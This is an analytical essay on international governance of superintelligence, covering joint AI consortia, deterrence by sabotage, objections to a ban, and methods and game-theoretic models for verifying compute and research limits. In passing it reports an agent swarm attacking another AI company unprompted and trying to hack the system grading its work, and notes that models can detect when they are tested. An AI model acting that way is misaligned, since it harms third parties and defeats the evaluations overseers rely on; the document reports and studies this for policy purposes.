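Forethought's consortium would put China in much the same position. China would not be a founder, and to receive the project's benefits it would have to stop frontier training while an American-led group built superintelligence. Forethought hopes China will join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. China could buy shares and votes, but not enough to outvote the United States.

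The comparison with 1946 also has limits. Brundage points out that governments created nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI, so different people have a stake in the outcome. He also notes that the best chips depend on ASML's machines, which gives the Netherlands and its allies unusual leverage. Perhaps more important, nobody has built a superintelligence, so the United States and China could stop at roughly the same point, and neither would have to disarm while the other kept a finished weapon.

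Other differences make an AI monopoly harder to establish than an atomic one. A government can dismantle a bomb in front of witnesses, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Both countries already have large AI industries and would have to give up products that many people use. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 could have supplied electricity without building bombs, while an AI consortium's most valuable product might be the system that people fear.

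### Would it end the race?

A monopoly that worked would remove the fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. Its scientists could spend months or years on a safety problem, whereas a company that paused now might fall behind. Even Brundage's looser project would gain some time for safety work if its lead grew large enough, though he accepts that the length of any pause would depend on the strength of outside projects.

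Sharing the benefits also makes restraint more attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets an illustrative 10 from mutual restraint and 12 from racing alone. If a joint project adds more than 2 to the value of mutual restraint, a state that trusts its rival to hold back no longer has a reason to race. But the state must also trust the institution to deliver its share. Suppose the project adds 5, but another member takes it over with probability q and leaves the state with nothing. Restraint is then worth 15(1 − q), which exceeds 12 only if q is below 20%.

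A joint project could also provide a way to eventually lift a ban. The FLI statement does not specify who would do the research needed to meet its safety condition. A consortium could study dangerous systems under supervision while everyone else was legally barred from doing so.

The United States would also have to want such a body. Forethought argues that allies could offer money, talented researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if Washington refused. Some might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States built AGI alone. This follows the logic of MAIM, but the allies would drop the threat in return for a place in the project. Forethought thinks such threats would become plausible only if leaders believed that an intelligence explosion was close.

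### Power in one place

The same monopoly could give whoever controlled it power over everyone else. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project would make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes putting the AI in one place but dividing the authority over it, as governments do when they regulate an electricity monopoly. Riskier decisions would need approval from more people. Some decisions would go to randomly chosen citizens, because a country with its own secret project might use its votes to delay the joint one.

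Forethought would add physical safeguards by placing half of the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also encrypt the weights so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but each has a weakness. If any founder could use the switches alone, it could halt the whole project. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, since a computer has to decrypt a model to use it. Brundage observed that the protected parts of current chips were too small for a full-sized model, so this safeguard may depend on hardware that developers don't yet have.

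*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* extends the idea of a kill switch to every participating country. An international body would control computing resources, and each member could monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. In effect, members would have a legal right to the sabotage that MAIM leaves to spies and hackers. This would protect small countries, but it would also let more governments stop the project by mistake or for leverage.

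Countries outside a consortium would have even less protection. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that they might restrain a single leading country, and gain access to its models, by threatening war or cutting off its chip supplies. A consortium would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and might control the entire supply chain. Forethought believes a group of democracies might be less likely than one government to become a dictatorship. But if the group did abuse its power, it might be impossible to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing detailed plans for responding to an internal power grab, but such plans are useful only if the people who carry them out don't answer to those seizing power.

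### Building what a ban is meant to prevent

People who want superintelligence banned have another reason to distrust a joint project, which is that it might build superintelligence itself. Forethought's project would do so deliberately, and its larger training runs would speed up AI development. Forethought considers an earlier arrival worth accepting if the developers have more freedom to stop and start. That trade is reasonable if the project would use that freedom. But member governments would have invested enormous sums and would be waiting for new medicines and economic growth, so they could press for speed even without a rival.

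Research meant to improve safety could also leak. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that achieves the same ability with a smaller model that is easier to understand. Anyone who stole the method could use it to make a large model much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They also admit that putting all safety research in one institution might slow it down, since competing groups would try more approaches. A network of fewer than ten labs would reduce this problem but give thieves more places to attack.

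A better reply is to ban even the joint laboratory from developing certain kinds of AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a tiered system in which only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. This fits the FLI statement much better than Forethought's plan does, but it brings back the difficulty of defining superintelligence and raises the question of who would tell the laboratory to stop.

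### More to agree on than a cap

Like a cap, a monopoly requires governments to set a limit, find violators and decide what to do about them. They must also agree on where the laboratory will be, who will run it, how to count votes, whose values its AI will follow and how to divide the proceeds. Under a cap, they can postpone most of these questions until they want to lift the cap, and by then they may have years of experience with each other's inspectors.

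Supporters could reply that the body could start with fewer countries. Intelsat's founders did this, accepting a temporary agreement that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate. Forethought proposes the same approach, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States still needed other countries in 1973, if only to host ground stations, whereas a country that controlled the first AGI might not. Intelsat also let armed forces build their own satellites, and a similar exception for AI would break the body's monopoly.

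A small founding group also postpones the hardest negotiation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together and refuse advanced chips to any country without internationally certified regulation. This requires much less agreement than a treaty with China, but one side would be imposing the ban on the other, and the ban would last only until the excluded side could make enough chips of its own. A monopoly that included both the United States and China would require more trust at the start than a cap would. Members could build some of that trust through Brundage's gradual exchanges of computing power and joint work on security. Neither side would need to finish these steps before agreeing to a cap.

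## The case for neither a ban nor mutual threats

The arguments for treaties and for threats of sabotage rest on the same three premises: superintelligence would be dangerous, it could arrive soon, and governments could stop one another from building it. People who reject both usually dispute at least one of these premises, but they differ on which.

### Is it too early for a ban?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, doubts that superintelligence is either dangerous or near. In June 2026 he compared banning it to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so legislators in 1920 would have had no jet engines to inspect and no accidents to learn from. A ban might also have prevented the research that made jets safe.

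LeCun used aircraft to make a related point in an older interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said Eliezer Yudkowsky and others imagine that someone will switch on a slightly flawed superintelligence and immediately lose control of it. He likened this to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said. He expects developers to make AI safe as engineers made aircraft safe, through testing and gradual improvement.

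He also thinks the AI industry is on the wrong path. In April 2026 he said that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not the future of AI. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he believes human-like intelligence will need a new approach, and that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart".

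LeCun could be right about human-like intelligence and still be wrong about the timing. Language models already do a growing share of the research at Anthropic, and they might help someone find the new approach sooner. His argument is also stronger against a compute cap than against a ban. If language models cannot lead to superintelligence, MIRI's cap would hold back useful and fairly harmless products, while a law against superintelligence alone would do little harm as long as nobody could build it. But the British and American bills also restrict precursors, so his objection applies more strongly to them.

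Supporters of a ban can reply that engineers made aircraft safer by learning from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners to carry passengers, broke up in flight. Investigators blamed metal fatigue, which the manufacturer's tests had missed, and later designs avoided the fault. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to investigate, and testing may not reveal the danger beforehand, because current models can often detect when they are being tested. This is why Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for another accident. A ban would also be easier to agree on now than later because, as Katzke and Futerman observed, no economy depends on superintelligence yet.

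### Keeping a democratic lead

Other opponents of a ban accept that AI is powerful and advancing fast, and conclude that democracies must stay ahead. In the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that a freeze would hand the advantage to Beijing. During the Cold War, he writes, the United States could close a missile gap by building missiles faster. But he quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, warning that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

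Whether Brose is right depends on how AI improves. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, six months later. If capability doubles every year, the American system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese one. Suppose instead that improvement feeds on itself, so that capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it runs away. When the United States has 12 months left and China has 18, the American system is 1.5 times as capable. Eleven months later, it is seven times as capable. A lost lead becomes permanent only in this second case, but that case is an intelligence recursion, in which the leader could also lose control.

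In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar objection. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant.

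In American politics the argument is often simpler. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said the United States led China by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes President Trump's refusal to slow AI down to the same rivalry.

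A treaty looks especially bad from this point of view, because it might bind only the governments that kept their word. An American company that broke the rules would have to hide its work from journalists, courts and its own employees, while a secret Chinese project might face much less scrutiny. This objection is about enforceability, so someone who makes it can accept that superintelligence is dangerous, and may fear it most in Chinese hands.

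Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a pact could work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on brakes they can enforce. Each would still need enough confidence that the other was holding back, but that confidence would come from evidence rather than goodwill. Her proposal therefore depends on the quality of the evidence, and a government that expected inspectors to miss a secret project would still have reason to refuse.

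Insisting on a permanent American lead could also prevent a treaty. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it in second place for good, and that the United States will need to back its offer of a mutual deal with threats. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position in 1946.

Pursuing a lead also fits poorly with deterrence. MAIM requires governments to leave their own projects open to sabotage, which a government determined to stay ahead would hardly do.

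### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that the danger is serious and may be close, but he wants to slow AI development, not halt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, gives two reasons for his concern. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

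He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their faults would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

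1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as employees. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination could be illegal.
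3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

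The second essay outlines a law for frontier AI that would require companies to assess risks, undergo independent testing and admit evaluators. The law would also let the government block dangerous models, including those used only internally. Amodei also proposes a speed limit on intelligence recursion. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make later models more capable, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

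Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

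The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results as medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
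| A 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The training delay gains about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic gives up, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small because research continues during the delay. A waiting period does more because it applies again with every new model and slows research. The estimate for the longest wait is on the high side because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

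These results also weaken an argument from the White House. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Fox News that companies worried about their own technology could just stop, and that nobody had to force them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？*, 2026). Anthropic has now postponed one training run, with an expected benefit of a few days. Even if it stopped completely, its American competitors could soon take its place. Amodei says the companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

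A country that slows down alone faces a similar limit. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The longest wait in the table would fit within that lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for would not, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China also slowed down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei supports several bills to restrain China, including one on chip security, but their effect would have to be large.

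Lifland thinks that even two years would be far too short. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback concedes something to those who want to protect the American lead, but the United States would race only after talks had failed.

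Amodei's commercial position also raises doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when the September essay appeared. Amodei says that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the influence on competitors doesn't justify the faster progress. Still, Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please investors.

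His objection to a halt may also be softening. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, although he doubted it would last. He seems to object less to the aim of a conditional ban than to the idea that governments could sustain one.

### Preparing society for advanced AI

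Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For example, an AI system might discover a drug in a day, but the drug would still have to go through years of clinical trials. They would ask which trials could be faster without being less safe, and would reform other institutions with the same aim.

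Kapoor and colleagues build on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so rely mainly on slowing AI down. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they expect capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

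They also doubt that an intelligence recursion is as near as many forecasts imply. Most tests of automated research use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly at those. But when they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

The case for mutual threats weakens, along with the case for a ban, if a state that built the most capable AI would still need years to test new weapons, manufacture them and train people to use them. Its rivals could see the change coming and respond, and would have much less reason to sabotage a data centre. Resilience also has a practical advantage over any treaty, because a country that protects its power grid is safer whether or not China does the same.

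Supporters of a ban can answer that a hostile AI system wouldn't need a company to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without either. Current models' failure at open-ended research is also weak evidence about the next generation, which is why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests. And if institutions change slowly, as they argue, institutions will also be slow to build better defences and may not have enough time unless somebody slows AI down.

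## Whether a secret violation could be seen in time

A government can't sabotage or punish a project it doesn't know about. Threats and treaties therefore both depend on noticing a breakout (a rush to build superintelligence by a state that had been holding back) in time to respond.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states relying on deterrence would learn of a rival's breakthrough in time, because rival projects are hard to observe and AI can improve in sudden jumps. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they would arise in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that without cooperative measures, rational states would escalate anyway. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

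A government could sign a ban and still run a secret project, but a treaty lets each side inspect more. Its members can still use the satellites, spies and intercepted messages available to states that rely on threats, and they can also demand records, count chips, question staff and enter buildings.

### Finding the chips

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify because frontier AI requires it. The table lists the main methods and how ready each one is.

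| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Available now |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Could start as soon as governments allowed access |
| Sales records and inspectors at chip factories | Where old and new chips went | Records exist, but no shared register does |
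| Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Secret projects | Long established in other fields |
| Digital proof of a chip's identity | Whether a chip is genuine | Exists |
| Recording a data centre's traffic and checking samples | Whether chips are training models or only running them | Needs development |

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips by combining companies' reports, supply records, electricity use and tips from insiders. They could also carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

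Large sites are much easier to find than small ones because they use far more electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 of these chips need about 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. The 16 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored need about 20 kilowatts, which a small workshop might use.

Outsiders can already check some declarations without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that the construction did not always match. But satellite images can't show how many chips are inside a building or what they are being used for.

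*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech form of verification that governments could start immediately, in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. The paper explains that chips could instead report their location remotely, which would require fewer visits but more advanced technology.

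*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Verifying some would take only existing hardware, but others would require major investment in new equipment.

### Telling training from ordinary use

MIRI's treaty and most others would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to count chips and also tell whether a data centre was running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. Counting would be enough if a treaty required all chips to be switched off. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then replace some visits with tamper-resistant features built into the chips once engineers had developed them.

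Some of the technology needed to detect a secret violation already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a conference talk, points out that processors can already prove to an outsider that they are, for example, real Nvidia chips. Proof that a chip is genuine does not show whether it is being used for prohibited work.

One way to detect or hinder training is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. Chips that train a model together have to share large updates, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send back answers. At one byte per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is about a trillion bytes, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 million bytes per second. This would greatly slow ordinary training, but developers can compress updates and share them less often, so a limit on traffic might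 not be enough on its own.

Another way is to record what goes in and out of a data centre and check samples later. The operator declares which model it is running. Inspectors then choose a few recorded answers at random, run the declared model on the same questions and see whether the results match. They need to check only a small share of the answers. If they test one in 1,000, an operator that falsifies 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

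The recording equipment can cause disputes, because each government may suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from this raw evidence whether the operator had complied.

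None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a system that governments could add to existing data centres, doesn't cover hidden sites, which it describes as more of a political problem than a technical one. Better checks on declared chips may even encourage a cheating government to move its project to a hidden site.

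### Watching research

Research is harder to monitor than chips because much of it needs only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the kind of research ban in MIRI's treaty. About half of the new algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

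A secret research group would still eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher puts the number of people worth monitoring at perhaps tens of thousands, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. Making the research a crime would scare off investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

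The paper lists 28 methods and rates whistleblowers and espionage as probably the best ways to find secret projects. A treaty could include payments for whistleblowers like those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone informing on a government might value asylum for their whole family more than money. Governments could also interview researchers, search laboratories under an international warrant, or run sting operations in which undercover agents pretend to represent a secret project to catch anyone willing to join it or supply it with chips.

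Companies that declared themselves would face closer supervision. Full-time inspectors could work inside them, and an AI system could read their code and report only violations, which would keep most of their methods private. But inspectors would have to make sure each company had given the system all its code and that nobody had tricked it. Outside testers could also look for unexplained improvements in a company's models. A surprising result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because scientists can't predict a model's abilities well and models increasingly recognise tests.

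Inspectors could also check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A government that discovered a better algorithm in a secret laboratory would want to use it in its large data centres to get the most from it, and inspectors there would see the undeclared technique. The check would therefore limit what a government could gain from secret research, unless it also had a large secret data centre.

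Whistleblower programmes, interviews, espionage and signed declarations of compliance would be fairly easy to introduce. Checks on how people use chips need much more research. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

That problem will grow as AI takes over more research. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and any of the experts could talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need far fewer people, so whistleblowers will become less useful against secret projects, the kind they are best at exposing. AI systems are also easier to copy and hide than researchers, though monitoring them raises fewer objections about rights. AI already does a substantial share of Anthropic's research, so there may be little time left to start a treaty that relies on human informants.

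### Plan A

The most detailed attempt to fit these methods into a working agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a story about what governments should do, not a forecast of what they will do. In the story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments reach their agreement in 2029 and begin a five-year pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. Until then, companies may keep building more capable systems, but only below a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. During the pause, researchers use the existing systems to work out how to build superintelligence safely. China has a reason to accept because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

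Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how each country would check on the other. Both would send auditors to the few factories that make advanced chips. Each country would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could monitor them. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

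If a country owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s, even 1.5% of them would be 150,000, more than six times what Nesov thinks a developer would need to match the first Fable 5 model in 100 days. But the secret project would be competing with a world that had far more computing power and was also trying to slow the search for better algorithms. The hidden chips would matter most if someone found a way to use them much more efficiently.

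A participant in a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A raised the possibility that, if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and the deal would hold only if both were too afraid of superintelligence to try. The participant was criticising a stricter alternative, in which officials would share discoveries that the public never saw. Plan A has the same weakness because it would publish research.

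The plan also relies on monitoring technology that isn't ready and, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, should take one or two years to develop. The essay calls the agreement "trustless" because neither side would have to believe the other's promises. Friedman disputes the word in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each government would still have to trust the first declaration of how many chips existed, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settled disputes. It would also have to trust that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that monitoring can expose a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as circumstances change.

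### A model of the response window

Even reliable monitoring is useful only if it works quickly enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a pause like Plan A's could last. The response window in the model begins when the secret work starts, so any delay in detection leaves less time to respond.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. It slows as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to learn. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

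Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but they keep acquiring computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme that starts one year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning, and one that starts after two years can do it four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country has broken the agreement.

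Each government compares four possible outcomes. In Gan's main example, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country can therefore expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs:

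| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a harsher assumption than Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody were watching.

Monitoring has to pass two tests. The first is deterrence. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose an ongoing violation, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of exposing a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

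e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w.

The second test is whether both countries would participate. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

A shorter window raises the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating, but not the amount that both countries will accept. The two amounts are equal when 0.383/w = 0.0556, which gives a window w of 6.89 months. Monitoring can deter cheating at a level both countries will accept only if the window is longer than that.

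This limit falls between the month-18 and month-24 rows below. The last column must be above 1, because each country can get 1 by refusing the agreement and racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

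At month 18, the window is 7.10 months, so deterrence requires m to be 0.383/7.10, or 0.0539. This lowers each country's payoff from the agreement by about 1.46, from 2.5 to 1.04, which is still slightly better than racing.

At month 24, the window is down to 5.74 months and the cost of deterrence has risen to 1.80. Subtracting that cost from the payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement leaves 0.70, so both countries would rather race. They could reduce monitoring to the most they were willing to pay for, but a country that cheated would then have a 73% chance of succeeding. Its expected payoff from cheating, before the cost of monitoring, would be 2.60, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. The window falls below the critical value at month 18.9, long before the end of a five-year pause.

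Deterrence in this sense also offers less assurance than many governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. The threat of exposure deters cheating only because the consequences are severe enough to make the gamble unattractive on average. A government that wanted a 90% chance of exposing a breakout at the start of the pause would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, which is more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

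### How much the date can move

Gan calls the payoffs and costs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The date is very sensitive to some of the other choices too:

| Change to the main example | Critical window in months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
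| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never holds |

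In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement hold until so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement. The uncertainty about what monitoring would cost is easily wide enough to include both cases.

The last row is the most worrying for the United States and China. A follower six months behind but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, because it would rely on its own growing research capacity. An agreement would become possible if monitoring cost half as much, since 4.4 months exceeds 3.45. Export controls that keep China's computing power below America's would also lengthen the window, but they might make China less willing to sign.

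The model's results also depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes the follower wins once it overtakes the paused leader. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader stayed paused for the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the model's final milestone first, because it does research much faster. A follower's breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it makes an attack possible. Separately, if 12 months of secret progress at full speed would give the leader a decisive advantage, its window also shrinks, and the agreement holds only until month 12.4.

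Gan also applies the agreement model to a scenario in which AI is far more dangerous than in the main example, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. In this case, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

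The 18.9-month figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a real treaty would last, but the mechanism behind it is more reliable. As long as computing power keeps growing and a cheater can use it, a state can keep the same visible lead and still have less time to respond. A treaty that fixed its inspection schedule on the first day would therefore become less safe every month.

### Do the extra months repay the lost secrets?

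In Gan's main example, a cheating follower secretly resumes its whole research programme. Registers and inspections would make that difficult, because the follower could use only chips that inspectors had missed. Gan's equations suggest that if it could secretly use only 1.5% of its computing power, the share expected to go undetected under Plan A, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed. At the start of the pause, it would need about 24 months to catch up, twice as long as in the main example.

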